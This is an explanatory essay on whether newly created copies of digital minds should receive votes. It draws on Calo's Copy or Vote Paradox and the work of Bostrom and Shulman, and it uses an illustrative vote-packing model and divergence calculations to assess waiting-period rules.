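# Voting rights for newly created copies of digital minds

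## What are copies of digital minds, and why do they trouble one person, one vote?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. Its whole state is data, so a computer could copy it like any other file, producing a second mind with the same memories, opinions and political loyalties. Modern democracies rest on the principle of one person, one vote. If a digital mind and its copies each had a vote, anyone who could afford enough computers could add thousands of voters to the roll. The literature on when, if ever, a new copy should gain a vote is small, consisting of one forum discussion from 2013, short passages in philosophy and law papers, and a few later posts.

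Most of that literature is about emulations. To make one, engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail and run a working model of it, which would then think and remember as the scanned person did. The economist Robin Hanson has written at length about an economy of such minds, which he calls "ems". AIs of other designs may also count as digital minds. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious, and that some AIs with architectures quite unlike a brain could be too.

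No digital mind votes anywhere today. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, a 20% chance that someone will have created one by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2050, though Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience, but they expected machine-learning systems to be the first to have it. The question of voting rights may therefore first arise for minds that are not brain simulations.

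### Copying, merging and running speed

Copying a digital mind means saving its complete state at one moment and starting a second process from that state. The mind that was already running is the original, and the new one is the copy. At first the two are internally identical, so both remember the same childhood and the decision to make a copy. They have separate experiences from the first second, and the differences that build up between them are called their divergence. An original and all its descendants, including copies of copies, form a lineage. A saved state that is not running is a backup, which cannot think or vote until someone starts it.

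Lineages could also shrink through merging, which means either recombining two copies into one mind or passing one copy's memories to another and then ending the first. Nobody knows how well either procedure would work on copies that had lived apart for a year, though copies separated for only an afternoon would have far less to reconcile.

Digital minds could also run at different speeds. Bostrom and Shulman treat subjective time as proportional to the speed of computation, so a mind on hardware ten times as fast would experience ten days in one calendar day. A government with a four-year term would be in office for forty years of that mind's life.

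### How the question arose

On 6 June 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted *Ideas wanted* on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Starting from Hanson's ems, he asked whether democratic government could survive in a world of copies, whether it should, and how much of it. The institute planned to analyse those questions and wanted original ideas first. As a starting point, Armstrong listed features of an idealised democracy, among them legitimacy, an equal vote for each person, stability, competition between governing ideas, and a barrier against any one group holding power indefinitely. He said he was not claiming that democracies achieve all this.

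Armstrong did not say which of these features copying would damage. The equal vote could survive formally, since every mind, copy or not, would still cast exactly one vote. The barrier against permanent rule looks much more vulnerable, because a group that wins an election by making more copies than its rivals can do the same at the next one, and it may have more money by then.

The post drew about sixty comments. Many went off topic, discussing whether democracy is worth keeping or proposing to hand government to a single powerful AI. Several short replies suggested rules for copies' votes. One commenter asked whether an em running ten times as fast should have ten times the voting power, and the reply was that if money buys speed, this would give the rich more power.

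One commenter described a problem that makes a special rule for copies seem necessary. If every running instance gets a vote, the state has to restrict who may make copies. But people would go on making them, because copies would be valuable to anyone rich enough to run them. The commenter thought the result would be either a huge majority of unlicensed copies without votes or an illegal underworld of copies that the government represses by force.

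Two years later, *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) described much the same problem in American constitutional law and called it the "Copy or Vote Paradox". Ryan Calo, a law professor, imagined an AI that announces it is self-aware, a claim that nobody can discredit. The AI has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, the 1942 case in which the US Supreme Court described procreation as a basic civil right, and it claims that right in the only way it can, by copying itself. Its copies believe that they should count towards representation in Congress, and eventually they demand a path to the vote. Calo thought that granting both rights to a being that can copy itself indefinitely would overwhelm the system of government, which leaves the question of which right the law should deny.

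States receive seats in the House of Representatives according to their population, so copies counted as residents would shift power towards the states that host them, even if none of the copies voted.

Calo left his question open. He doubted that AI would approach human intelligence in the foreseeable future, and he told the story mainly to complain that scholars who write about conscious machines pick one manageable question, such as whether anyone may switch the machine off, and ignore everything that follows from it. But he kept returning to the dilemma. The Boston Globe (2017) quoted him asking whether an AI that can make ten million versions of itself every second should get a vote for each. *Keynote Address*, a talk of his published the next year, joked that such a machine could "vote early and vote often". The AI in the talk can also procreate by combining with another algorithm,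 or by generating a new version of itself with certain characteristics. The dilemma therefore arises whenever voters can be made to order, even if they are not exact copies.

Bostrom and Shulman state the point in its most general form. They write that once it becomes possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. They offer this, like everything else in their paper, as a tentative proposition that they do not officially endorse. It leaves more options than Calo's choice does, because a society can modify its voting rules without denying copies the vote, and it can regulate copying without banning it. The proposition also requires the minds to be reliable as well as cheap to produce, since paying for a crowd of new voters does not secure an election if nobody can predict their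 choices.

### Ada and the 21 copies

In an invented example, a community has 1,000 voters, of whom 510 oppose a measure and 490 support it. One supporter, a digital mind called Ada, makes copies of herself that vote as she does. If each copy gets one vote, 20 copies produce a tie at 510 each, and a twenty-first passes the measure by 511 to 510, even though nobody has changed their mind.

To change the result, Ada needs as many copies as the gap between the two sides, plus one, however large the community is. The same 21 copies would overturn a vote in an electorate of a million that split 500,010 to 499,990. Close votes take the fewest copies to overturn, and they are also the ones people most want to overturn.

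A stricter voting threshold means Ada needs more copies, but it doesn't remove the problem. If the measure needed two-thirds of the votes cast, she would have to make 530 copies, which would give her side 1,020 votes out of 1,530. If it needed only a simple majority, but she were its only supporter and 999 voters opposed it, she would need 999 copies. Copies can make copies, so the number of Adas can double each round, and ten rounds turn one Ada into 1,024.

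Creating copies in order to gain votes is vote-packing. But the vote count would be the same if Ada had wanted 21 colleagues for a large project and had never thought about the election. A rule based only on the fact of copying will treat both cases alike, even though the copies in the second case have done nothing wrong.

Ada's opponents may include digital minds too. Suppose one of them answers her twenty-first copy with a copy of his own, which restores the tie. If they both keep making copies, the side with the larger budget for computers wins the vote. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* worried about people who multiply themselves right before an election and merge again right after. Merging would make extra votes even cheaper, because these people would pay for only a few days of computing for each one.

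The example assumes that the copies stay loyal. Whether they do depends partly on what Ada wants, so vote-packing works better for causes than for private favours. Bostrom and Shulman point out that copying AIs with non-indexical goals, meaning goals that make no reference to whoever holds them, produces a population of identically motivated agents. If Ada wants a cleaner river, so does every copy of her. But if she wants a bigger house for herself, each of her 21 copies wants one for itself, and a measure that grants one only to the original may lose their support.

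Vratko_Polak, another LessWrong user, disagreed that copying creates a new problem. Vratko_Polak argued that elections exist to detect shifts in power without open conflict, and that how a party gained its power doesn't matter in a democracy. On this view, Ada's copies add strength to her side, so an accurate count should include them. But twenty-one minds on rented servers may add no strength if they are unable to fight, strike or even pay their own bills, and giving each of them a vote would then register a shift in power that had not happened. Vratko_Polak granted that vote totals can differ greatly from actual power, and expected trouble if ems differ in personal power more than children and adults do now. Anyone who defends equal votes as fair, rather than as a substitute for civil war, has little reason to accept Vratko_Polak's premise about the purpose of elections.

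### Why children have not posed the same problem

People already create new voters by having children, and many parents would like their children to share their politics. But if Ada were human and tried to pass the measure this way, in most countries she would wait 18 years for her first extra vote, long after the community had settled the matter. She would also have to feed, house and school every child in the meantime.

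Ada also could not count on her children's votes. Suppose that each child votes her way with probability *p* and against her otherwise. On average, each child then adds 2*p* − 1 votes to her margin. If *p* is 0.6, to take an illustrative figure, a child adds a fifth of a vote, and Ada would need more than 100 children to expect to overcome a deficit of 20. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* observed that children's politics already correlate highly with their parents', and that their religion does so even more. But even at *p* = 0.75, she would need more than 40 children, whereas a copy with *p* close to 1 immediately adds almost a whole vote.

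The long wait also gives teachers, friends and political opponents 18 years to change a child's mind, and gives everyone else several elections to notice a growing faction and respond. Differences in birth rates still cause political conflict among humans. Another commenter compared copying minds to one ethnic group outbreeding its neighbours, but a thousand times faster, and remarked that people already kill each other over the slow version. Bostrom and Shulman also say that fast, cheap and possibly industrial reproduction causes problems that human reproduction either does not cause or causes much more slowly.

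Cost limits human reproduction, and it may be the limit that is easiest to remove by accident. Bostrom and Shulman note that a universal safety net, such as a basic income, would require limits on the reproduction of digital minds in the short run. In the 2013 discussion, someone had already asked what would stop a person who is content to live at the guaranteed minimum from making as many copies as possible and letting the government pay or collapse. This problem and the voting problem make each other worse. If the state covers every copy's upkeep, Ada can pack an election with her copies at public expense, and they can then vote to raise the allowance.

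### Four kinds of rule

A society that wants to avoid Calo's choice can let digital minds copy themselves and attach conditions to the votes that result. The proposals for doing so are of four kinds:

- Under a waiting-period rule, a copy may vote once a fixed time has passed since its creation.
- Under a divergence test, a copy may vote once a measured difference from its original passes a threshold.
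- Under an assimilation test, a copy may vote once it has shown that it holds the community's values.
- Under a shared-vote rule, copying creates no new votes, and the lineage divides or jointly casts the votes it already had.

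## Does a new copy have its own claim to a vote?

Under each of the four kinds of rule, a new copy has to wait for its vote, pass a test for it, or hold only part of one. If the copy has no claim to a vote, these restrictions don't wrong it, and a society can pick whichever rule is easiest to run. If it does have a claim, whoever imposes the rule owes it a justification.

### The case for a vote from the first minute

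One minute after it starts running, a copy of an adult named Ada is already a separate subject, and Ada would feel nothing if somebody deleted it. The copy can sign a contract, owe tax or commit fraud without her knowledge, so the law binds it too. States keep small children off the electoral roll because they cannot yet judge what they would be voting on. That reason does not exclude the copy, which remembers every campaign speech Ada heard and understands the ballot as well as she does.

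*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) suggests testing any arrangement between humans and digital minds against two principles from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both principles concern moral status, which a being has if it matters morally for its own sake.

- Substrate non-discrimination: what a mind runs on makes no difference to its moral status. A brain and a computer program that work alike and have identical conscious experiences matter equally.
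- Ontogeny non-discrimination: a being's origin makes no difference either, so two beings that match in function and experience matter equally even if one was born and the other was copied.

A faithful emulation has the same moral status as the human it models under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, and a copy has the same status as its original under ontogeny non-discrimination. The ontogeny principle applies most clearly in the copy's first minute, before its experiences differ from the original's. Bostrom and Shulman mention a possible exception for theories on which relationships affect status. Mary Ann Warren, for example, holds that pets and babies gain status from their ties to others. But she also thinks that certain psychological capacities are enough on their own, so a copy of an adult would keep its status even if it had not yet formed any relationships.

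Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, reached the same view in a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that each copy would matter as much as if it were the only one, just as being a twin does not make a person matter less.

Sebo was talking about moral consideration, but twins also have equal votes. Identical twins who vote the same way all their lives still get a vote each, as do a husband and wife who always vote alike. Agreement between two voters is therefore no reason to take a vote from either of them. However, nobody can create thousands of twins in the week before an election. Someone who objects to Ada's copies because she chose how many there would be can accept the comparison with twins and still object.

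### Equal status without equal power

Tourists and ten-year-olds have the same moral status as adult citizens, but most countries don't let them vote in national elections. Equal moral status means that a copy's pain or death matters as much as its original's, but it doesn't by itself show that the copy should have an equal share of political power.

Bostrom and Shulman say that two beings with the same moral status need not be treated the same in every respect. For example, a hospital might give a scarce life-saving treatment to a younger patient over an older one because the younger patient will benefit more. They apply this point to votes, suggesting that copies made through illegal mass-replication might face limits on their political power that similar minds with a different origin do not, to weaken the incentive for making such copies and to contain the effects.

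That suggestion is consistent with ontogeny non-discrimination only because it concerns power rather than status. It covers only large-scale illegal copying, so it gives no reason to restrict the votes of the 21 colleagues Ada lawfully made for a project. It also deters only people who want the votes. A firm that makes 10,000 copies to do its accounts doesn't care whether they can vote, so the deterrent burdens only the copies.

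*Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey 2010) argues that states are usually wrong to take the vote from convicted criminals, because criminals still have a stake in political decisions. If that stake is enough reason to let a criminal vote, it should also be enough for a copy that was created illegally but had no other part in the crime.

The case against an immediate vote is mostly about consequences. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could vastly outnumber humans, and that ordinary democratic principles would then entitle them to political control, including over transfer payments and the property system. Humans might lose their income and homes through votes that followed the normal rules.

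### What if humans could duplicate themselves?

Limits aimed only at digital minds look like prejudice, so Shulman and Bostrom ask whether people would accept the same limits on humans with the same abilities. They think societies would restrict reproduction if humans could pour garden debris into a reactor and take out a baby every few minutes. Societies might make parents post a bond large enough to cover the child's needs, or issue a quota of permits. If humans could make exact duplicates of themselves, constitutions would probably change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". For example, the creator might have to share voting power with the duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that limits that would be acceptable for humans in these conditions may be acceptable for digital minds too.

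The two examples put the burden on different people. A parent who posts a bond pays for it, and the baby has all the rights of any other baby. When a creator shares a vote, the copies bear the burden too. If Ada divides her one vote equally with 21 copies, she and each copy have 1/22 of a vote.

Whether the loss of voting power is fair to a copy depends on how the copy was made. If Ada copied herself, every copy remembers weighing that loss and going ahead. Bostrom and Shulman note that the law already holds a person responsible for what an earlier stage of that person did. Each copy is a later stage of the Ada who chose to copy herself, just as the original is, so it has little ground for complaint.

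Suppose a thief copies the file of Ada, a digital mind, without her consent. In the human version, criminals duplicate a woman while she sleeps, and two women wake up, each certain that she is the one who went to bed. Neither agreed to be duplicated, and few people would say that either had forfeited half her vote. The comparison with humans gives good support to limits on copiers and on copies that remember choosing to copy. Limits on copies of an unwilling original would need another justification, such as there being so many copies that elections could not work without limits.

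The check has its own weakness, because people may accept an unjust rule. Even if human societies would restrict duplicates, they could be wrong to do so. Shulman and Bostrom themselves warn that past societies used similar arguments for privilege to justify oppressing other humans.

A common way to find fair rules is to ask people to choose them without knowing who they will be, and Sebo suggested something like this to 80,000 Hours for relations between humans and AI systems. With copies, the answer depends on how many individuals the chooser could turn out to be. If a million copies share a country with a thousand humans, a self-interested chooser with an equal chance of being anyone will almost certainly turn out to be a copy, and so will choose rules that favour copies. Giving the chooser an equal chance of being each copy assumes that every copy counts as a full person, which has not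 yet been decided.

### What theories of the franchise imply

Political theorists disagree about who belongs to the demos, the group entitled to take part in a democratic decision. They wrote their theories for humans, but most can be applied to a copy that is one minute old.

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political theorist Robert Goodin defended the principle in 2007, even though it seems to imply that everyone in the world should belong to the electorate. Under this principle, a new copy has a claim to a vote as soon as it exists, because laws on electricity prices, rented servers and the deletion of files all affect it. It has this claim wherever its server is, even if it is moved abroad.

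The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone bound by the laws. Robert Dahl's version includes all adults subject to the laws, except people with severe mental incapacity and "transients", who are only passing through. A new copy is subject to the laws from the start. It is not an adult by age, but the adulthood requirement is meant to ensure competent judgement, which a copy of a competent adult already has. The exception for transients matters more. It would exclude a copy that will merge with its original the day after the election, but not one that intends to stay. The two may be impossible to tell apart when they are a minute old, so an official would have to rely on what they say about their plans.

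Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people's power in any decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, and they reject equal power as the basic rule. On their view, everyone with a stake in a decision should have some power over it, and no one else should have any. They think equal votes are right in general elections only because citizens' stakes are roughly equal there.

They support this with a theorem. Let *I*ᵢ(*x*) measure how well option *x* serves person *i*'s interests, and let *f* be a function that can give extra importance to gains for people who are badly off. In a choice between *x* and *y*, person *i*'s vote has weight |*f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*))|. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the weight cast for *x* minus the weight cast for *y* equals the sum of *f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) over everyone minus the sum of *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*)). The option with the larger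 total therefore always wins.

This theorem doesn't rule out vote-packing. The sums include everyone who has interests, so if each of Ada's 21 copies has a full stake in a measure, they add 21 full weights to her side. By the rule's standard, her victory is correct, because more welfare now depends on the result.

The stakes rule does limit the influence of copies that Ada makes purely to support a cause. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to earn extra power. If Ada makes copies to vote for a cleaner river, but they will never leave their server, the river may hardly affect them, so their votes on it should count for very little.

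Weighting votes by stakes would also remove the discount on copies that exist only for polling day. Suppose a voter's stake in a four-year government is the fraction of the term for which the voter will exist. This measure is crude, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not propose it. A copy that merges after a week would then have 7/1,461 of a full vote. To overcome a deficit of 20 votes, Ada would need 4,175 of these copies instead of 21 that last the whole term. Her computing bill would be almost the same either way, because the short-lived copies would run for a total of 29,225 days and the others for 30,681. Anyone who can pay for longer-lived copies could still buy an election, however.

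In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby dispute how Brighouse and Fleurbaey weight votes. They argue from personal autonomy that a voter's weight should depend on how much the decision affects that voter, regardless of how much it affects others. On this view, a copy's vote would not lose weight because Ada had made another copy.

All these theories assume that the copy is the kind of being that could belong to a demos. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg (2022), in *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle can settle whether an AI should be included without an account of political patiency and political agency. Political patiency is whatever gives a being political standing independent of its relation to the state. Political agency is the capacity for intentional political action or judgement. Both depend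 on what a mind is like, so a new copy has them if its original does. If the original lacks them, its copies have no more claim to vote than it does.

A society that lets Ada vote therefore cannot exclude her copy for being the wrong kind of thing. It also cannot easily exclude the copy for incompetence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept age limits for children because most children become competent at similar ages, but a copy's age is not evidence of how competent it is.

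Brighouse and Fleurbaey also hold that people who cannot vote should still have their interests represented, if necessary by trustees who hold their share of power. Ada is the obvious trustee for a copy without a vote, but if she held the copies' shares, she could pack the election without even registering them. They do not want parents of large families to gain votes in this way, and would spread the representation of children across the whole electorate. Doing the same for copies would give Ada no advantage, but it would leave the copies dependent on voters who may resent them.

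### One person or two?

The answer may seem to depend on whether Ada and her copy are the same person. On this view, they should have one vote if they are and two if they are not.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a case that makes this question difficult. A man is one of identical triplets. His body is dying, and so are his two brothers' brains. Surgeons divide his brain and put one half into each brother's body. Two people wake up, each with his character and memories, and each sure that he is the man who went into surgery.

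The two resulting people cannot both be the original man in the strict sense, because they would then be identical to each other, and one can leave the hospital while the other stays in bed. There is no reason to identify him with one rather than the other. Yet it seems wrong to say that he has died. He would have survived if only one half of his brain had been successfully transplanted, and a second success should not count as his death. Parfit concluded that we can know everything that happened and still have no answer to which of the two he is. In his view, what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, meaning overlapping memories, intentions and character, and the man has that with both.

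When a computer copies Ada, her original process usually keeps running, which seems to mark one of the two as the real Ada. But an engineer could make the case as symmetrical as Parfit's by suspending her, starting her file on two new machines at the same moment, and erasing the old machine. Shulman and Bostrom also say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the existing one.

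Even if an election official could decide whether the two Adas are one person or two, the official would still not know how many votes to give them. If they are one person, they can still reach opposite conclusions about a measure, and "one person, one vote" doesn't determine which conclusion to count. If they are two people, one of them is new to the community, and states often make new people wait to vote, as they do with children and immigrants. The official's ruling also doesn't change what the two Adas think, what they need or which laws bind them, and the theories of the franchise rely on these facts.

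Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances of an AI might share collective rights and responsibilities, since two instances may be more alike than a human is to the same human decades earlier. The law treats Ada at 20 and Ada at 70 as one person, even though they may have little in common. But Ada and her copy, unlike her younger and older selves, vote in the same election, and each may need protection from what the other supports.

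### What should an electoral roll count?

For emulations, the state could give a vote to the program (the stored mind from which instances start), to each running instance, or to the lineage. With current AI systems, it is harder to say what counts as an instance, because one trained model can hold thousands of conversations at once on shared hardware.

The philosopher David Chalmers has distinguished several things that a user might be talking to. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a 2026 paper on assessing AI consciousness, lists them as the model, the hardware that runs it, a "virtual instance" and a "thread". According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever machines, and a thread is the whole conversation, even if the system switches models halfway through. Chalmers prefers threads when the model changes, but *Where is the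 Mind?* argues for virtual instances even then.

The choice of what to count would change the size of the electorate. Suppose a company has 1,000 open conversations, all of which begin on one model, and 200 of them switch once to a second model. Counting models gives two candidates for a vote, counting threads gives 1,000, and counting virtual instances gives 1,200. If threads or virtual instances were counted, a customer could add a candidate by opening a new conversation.

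None of these numbers is a count of minds with a claim to vote. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that if virtual instances or threads are conscious, one widely used model may contain many beings that matter morally. It also notes that a system might be conscious without mattering morally, for instance if none of its experiences felt good or bad. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) counts anything that meets enough criteria on a list as a digital mind, and leaves open whether such minds have thoughts or experiences.

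Another approach is to count agents by their psychology. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper about legal liability, looks for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, but concedes that swarms, easy copying and cooperation between different companies' models make the bundles hard to find. On this approach, Ada and 21 loyal copies could be a single agent. That may be sensible when a court is deciding whom to hold liable for a fraud they planned together. It works badly for an electoral roll, because the copies might form one bundle on the river and three on taxes, and the number of voters would change from one question to the next. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) notes that users recognise Claude, Anthropic's AI model, by its behaviour without knowing whether simultaneous runs with separate memories and plans are different agents, a question an electoral roll would have to settle.

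In a 2022 talk, *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, Sebo suggested that parts of minds, whole minds and groups of minds could all be moral subjects at the same time, and that the individual person may stop being the default unit of moral thinking. But he argued that even closely connected minds owe each other consideration and compromise as long as they have separate perspectives. If that is right, a state that registers the lineage leaves the claims of the copies inside it to the lineage's internal politics, where the original may own the hardware.

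Sebo told 80,000 Hours that what to count depends partly on what elections are for. If the purpose is to gather different perspectives to find the truth, 21 copies that reason exactly as Ada does add almost nothing. If the purpose is to add up preferences, each copy's preference counts, even though they all reason alike. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, found it strange that eight billion copies of one mind should together have as much voting power as the rest of society. Sebo agreed that it feels wrong, but he blamed a poor fit between the copies' moral importance and current institutions, and did not think it showed that the copies matter less.

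### Would withholding votes create a subordinate class?

A government that answers only to voters has little reason to protect anybody else. Copies that cannot vote cannot remove officials who let employers underpay or delete them. Bostrom and Shulman say that the most important purpose of the non-discrimination principles is to keep digital minds from becoming "an abused subordinate caste". They also worry that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself, or be copied to meet demand for its compliance, until its copies formed an enormous exploited underclass. These copies might sincerely accept their position, but their acceptance would not make it good.

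Even if exclusion were temporary, as it is for children, many copies might never get to vote. Most children live to vote, but Shulman and Bostrom expect that economic pressure could lead to very frequent replacement of digital minds, with huge numbers of short lives. A copy that exists for a three-month job might spend its whole life under a government it never had a chance to vote against. Its replacement would be in the same position, so there would always be a class without votes even if no rule excluded anyone permanently.

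A second reply is that copies can have rights without having votes. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Sebo distinguished between stakeholders, whose interests a government must consider, and participants, who help make its decisions. Courts could forbid torturing a copy that has no vote, or deleting it without its consent. This would be much better than having no rights, but voters and their representatives write the laws that courts apply, so the copies would have to rely on others to keep those protections.

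An original and its copy begin with the same opinions, but their interests can still conflict, for example over a law that lets originals delete their copies. This is a reason not to let the original vote on the copy's behalf. Opponents of women's suffrage used similar reasoning to argue that husbands could vote on behalf of their wives.

The most serious reply is that counting every copy equally can also create a subordinate class. If Ada has 999 copies and 999 neighbours who cannot copy themselves, she and her copies win every vote by 1,000 to 999 for as long as she pays for the computers and the copies stay loyal. The neighbours can still vote, but they have no influence on the result. Sebo told 80,000 Hours that he could not see how to prevent people from making thousands of copies before an election without disenfranchising individuals who exist "through no fault of their own". The neighbours'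 lack of influence is a good reason to limit what Ada and her copies can decide together, but not to deny any one copy a say.

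## Would a waiting period before voting work?

A commenter on *Ideas wanted* suggested giving new copies the vote after a "moderate period of time", so that they would have diverged from their originals. The commenter expected this rule to have problems, but thought it good enough for science fiction. Another commenter valued the delay because it would stop people from making copies just for polling day.

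A waiting period would stop last-minute copying simply by imposing a delay. It is much less certain that the copies' opinions would diverge, because something would have to change them during that time.

### Copies made for a single election

Ada, the digital mind who needs 21 copies to overturn a vote of 510 to 490, could start them on the morning of the vote and merge with them that evening. She would pay for 21 days of computing in total. A 30-day waiting period would raise this to 651 days, because each copy would have to run for 31 days. If she knows the election date, she can start the copies a month earlier. The extra computing may still be a low price for winning.

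The delay does force her to act before she knows how close the vote will be. If polls a month ahead suggest that her side is behind by 0 to 60 votes, she has to make 61 copies to be sure of winning. Her opponents can use the same month to notice the new names on the register and make copies of their own. The copies are also harder to merge after a month apart, and some may refuse. A short delay therefore helps prevent surprise copying, but it doesn't stop somebody who plans ahead.

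### How fast would opinions drift apart?

Nobody in the 2013 discussion said how long divergence would take. The following model is only illustrative. Let *r* be the vote correlation between a copy and its original, which is 1 if they always vote the same way and 0 if their votes are independent. Suppose that *r* starts at 1 and halves every *h* years, so that after *t* years

*r* = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

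It falls to 0.1 after about 3.32*h* years.

On a question that divides voters evenly, *r* equals 2*p* − 1, which is the average number of votes that each copy or child adds to Ada's margin. She therefore needs more than 20/*r* copies to expect to overcome a deficit of 20 votes.

| Half-life *h* | Years until *r* falls to 0.1 | *r* after 18 years | Copies Ada needs after an 18-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
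| 5 years | 16.6 | 0.08 | 243 |
| 50 years | 166 | 0.78 | 26 |
| 500 years | about 1,660 | 0.98 | 21 |

If *h* is 5, an 18-year wait means Ada needs more than ten times as many copies, but if *h* is 500, the wait doesn't change the number she needs. Nobody knows the true value of *h*, and opinions may not drift at a steady rate.

Drift also makes the copies less reliable. With *h* = 5, Ada's 243 copies would put her side ahead on average, but she would still lose about half the time. If the copies decided independently, she would need about 800 for a 95% chance of winning.

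### Minds that stay the same

Ada has reason to want a large *h*, and she may be able to choose it. In the 2013 discussion, someone asked whether a wait like the one for children could work for ems. A commenter replied "Dubious at best", arguing that people could design ems that do not diverge and that evolutionary pressure would favour them. Another commenter added that ems could shape their copies more precisely than humans can raise children, and that shorter generations would strengthen the pressure to outbreed other families.

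The pressure toward stable minds would exist even if nobody planned it. Suppose two lineages each make 1,000 copies and wait 18 years. In the model, copies with a half-life of 5 years add about 82 votes to their original's margin, and copies with a half-life of 500 years add about 975. If votes help a lineage get cheaper computing, the second lineage can afford more copies in the next round, and those copies inherit its stability. If political success did not help a lineage grow, elections would not select for stable minds. Employers still might, because a firm that has trained one worker and copied it has reason to want the copies to stay as they are.

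Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives further reasons to expect slow drift. He expects most ems to have a subjective age of 50 or more, and thinks minds become less flexible with experience. He also expects the copies of one human, which he calls a clan, to trust each other more than identical twins do, to act as a political unit, and to avoid arguing or competing among themselves.

Ada could also keep an ordinary, flexible mind from developing by restoring it to its first-day state every night. After 18 years, it would have run for the required time but would remember none of it. The waiting period would have to restart whenever someone restores a copy from a backup, and officials would need some way to detect these restorations.

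### What children and twins suggest

In the 2013 discussion, one defence of the rule was that society already has a version of it, since parents may teach children their values but the children must wait 18 years to vote.

Those years do not make children politically independent of their parents. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. parents pass along their religion and politics to their children* draws on a March and April 2019 online survey of 1,811 pairs, each with one parent and one teenager aged 13 to 17. As Baptist News Global reported, 81% of Republican or Republican-leaning parents had teenagers who leaned the same way, as did 89% of Democratic or Democratic-leaning parents. If the parents were evenly divided and all the remaining teenagers leaned towards the opposite party to their parents, the correlation would be about 0.7. Copies would show the same correlation after 18 years if *h*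 were about 35.

At that level of loyalty, 29 children would overcome Ada's deficit on average. The expense and the delay must therefore be most of what has kept people from packing elections with their children. However, the survey may overstate the loyalty of adult children, since none of the teenagers had reached voting age.

Agreement with a parent can also be partly accidental. An American study, *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification*, used two family surveys that recorded which party parents and children supported and what the children believed about their parents. The American Sociological Association reported the result as *More Than Half of 'Children' Misperceive or Reject Parents' Political Party Affiliations*. A child who wrongly thinks her parents are Republicans, and rejects that party, may end up a Democrat like them. Peter Hatemi, one of the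 researchers, said in Penn State's *Children don't necessarily follow their parents' political footsteps* that children "are not simply carbon copies of their parents". A digital copy remembers holding its original's beliefs, so it does not have to find out what they are and decide whether to agree.

Identical twins are a closer comparison. They share genes and usually a childhood, though not a memory of having been the same person. For *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes*, Rasmussen, Weinschenk and colleagues followed a panel of 2,471 twins over ten years. According to Dolan (2024), in *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology*, the twins were Danes born between 1970 and 1989 who answered questions about social and economic policy in 2009, 2012 and 2019. By comparing identical with fraternal twins, the researchers found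 that genes and environment both helped keep people's views stable, but they found no evidence that genes explained changes in those views.

Changes in social ideology came mainly from influences that both twins shared, while changes in economic ideology came from both shared and individual experiences. Shared influences move two people in the same direction. If the same holds for copies, 21 Adas who do the same work and read the same news could change their minds repeatedly without drifting apart. They might drift away from the original as a group. That would spoil her plan, but her neighbours would still face a bloc of 21 votes.

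Dolan also mentions earlier research attributing about 40% of the variation in political ideology to genes. In the standard twin model, that alone would give identical twins' ideology scores a correlation of 0.4. The correlation between their yes-or-no votes would be lower, about 0.26 if the scores follow a normal distribution and the vote divides people at the median. If a copy's inherited character works as genes do, *r* would level off at about 0.26 instead of approaching zero. On average, 77 copies would then be enough for Ada, however long they had waited. These figures are rough, because the Danish study covered one fairly homogeneous population and a copy inherits far more from its original than genes.

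### Calendar time and subjective time

A law that makes copies wait 18 years has to specify whether it counts calendar years or the years the copies experience. Hanson describes "kilo-ems", which run at 1,000 times human speed, and expects this to be the typical speed. A kilo-em lives through 18 subjective years in under seven days. If the law counted subjective time, Ada could start her copies at this speed a week before the election and they would qualify to vote.

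Counting calendar time creates the opposite problem. An 18-year wait would last 18,000 subjective years for a kilo-em. Hanson expects ems to become uncompetitive and retire within a few subjective centuries, and three centuries pass in less than four months at that speed. A typical em would therefore finish its career before it could vote.

Copies could also satisfy the calendar rule while barely changing. Hanson thinks the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so Ada could run her copies at a thousandth of human speed for about a thousandth of the price. After 18 calendar years, each copy would have lived through less than seven days and had almost no time to change its mind. Running all 21 would have taken only as much computing as running one em at human speed for 138 days.

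A law could require both a minimum calendar time and a minimum subjective time. The calendar minimum would prevent Ada from creating voters on short notice, and the subjective minimum would make her pay to run them for years of subjective time. To enforce the subjective minimum, officials would need to know how fast every copy had run throughout its life. Hanson warns that weighting votes by speed would require intrusive monitoring, and a subjective minimum would require much the same monitoring.

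### When would a patient copier still pay?

If Ada has to run 21 copies for 18 subjective years each, she needs 378 years of computing at human speed. Running them for a week each would take about 0.4 years, so the waiting period multiplies her computing bill by more than 900.

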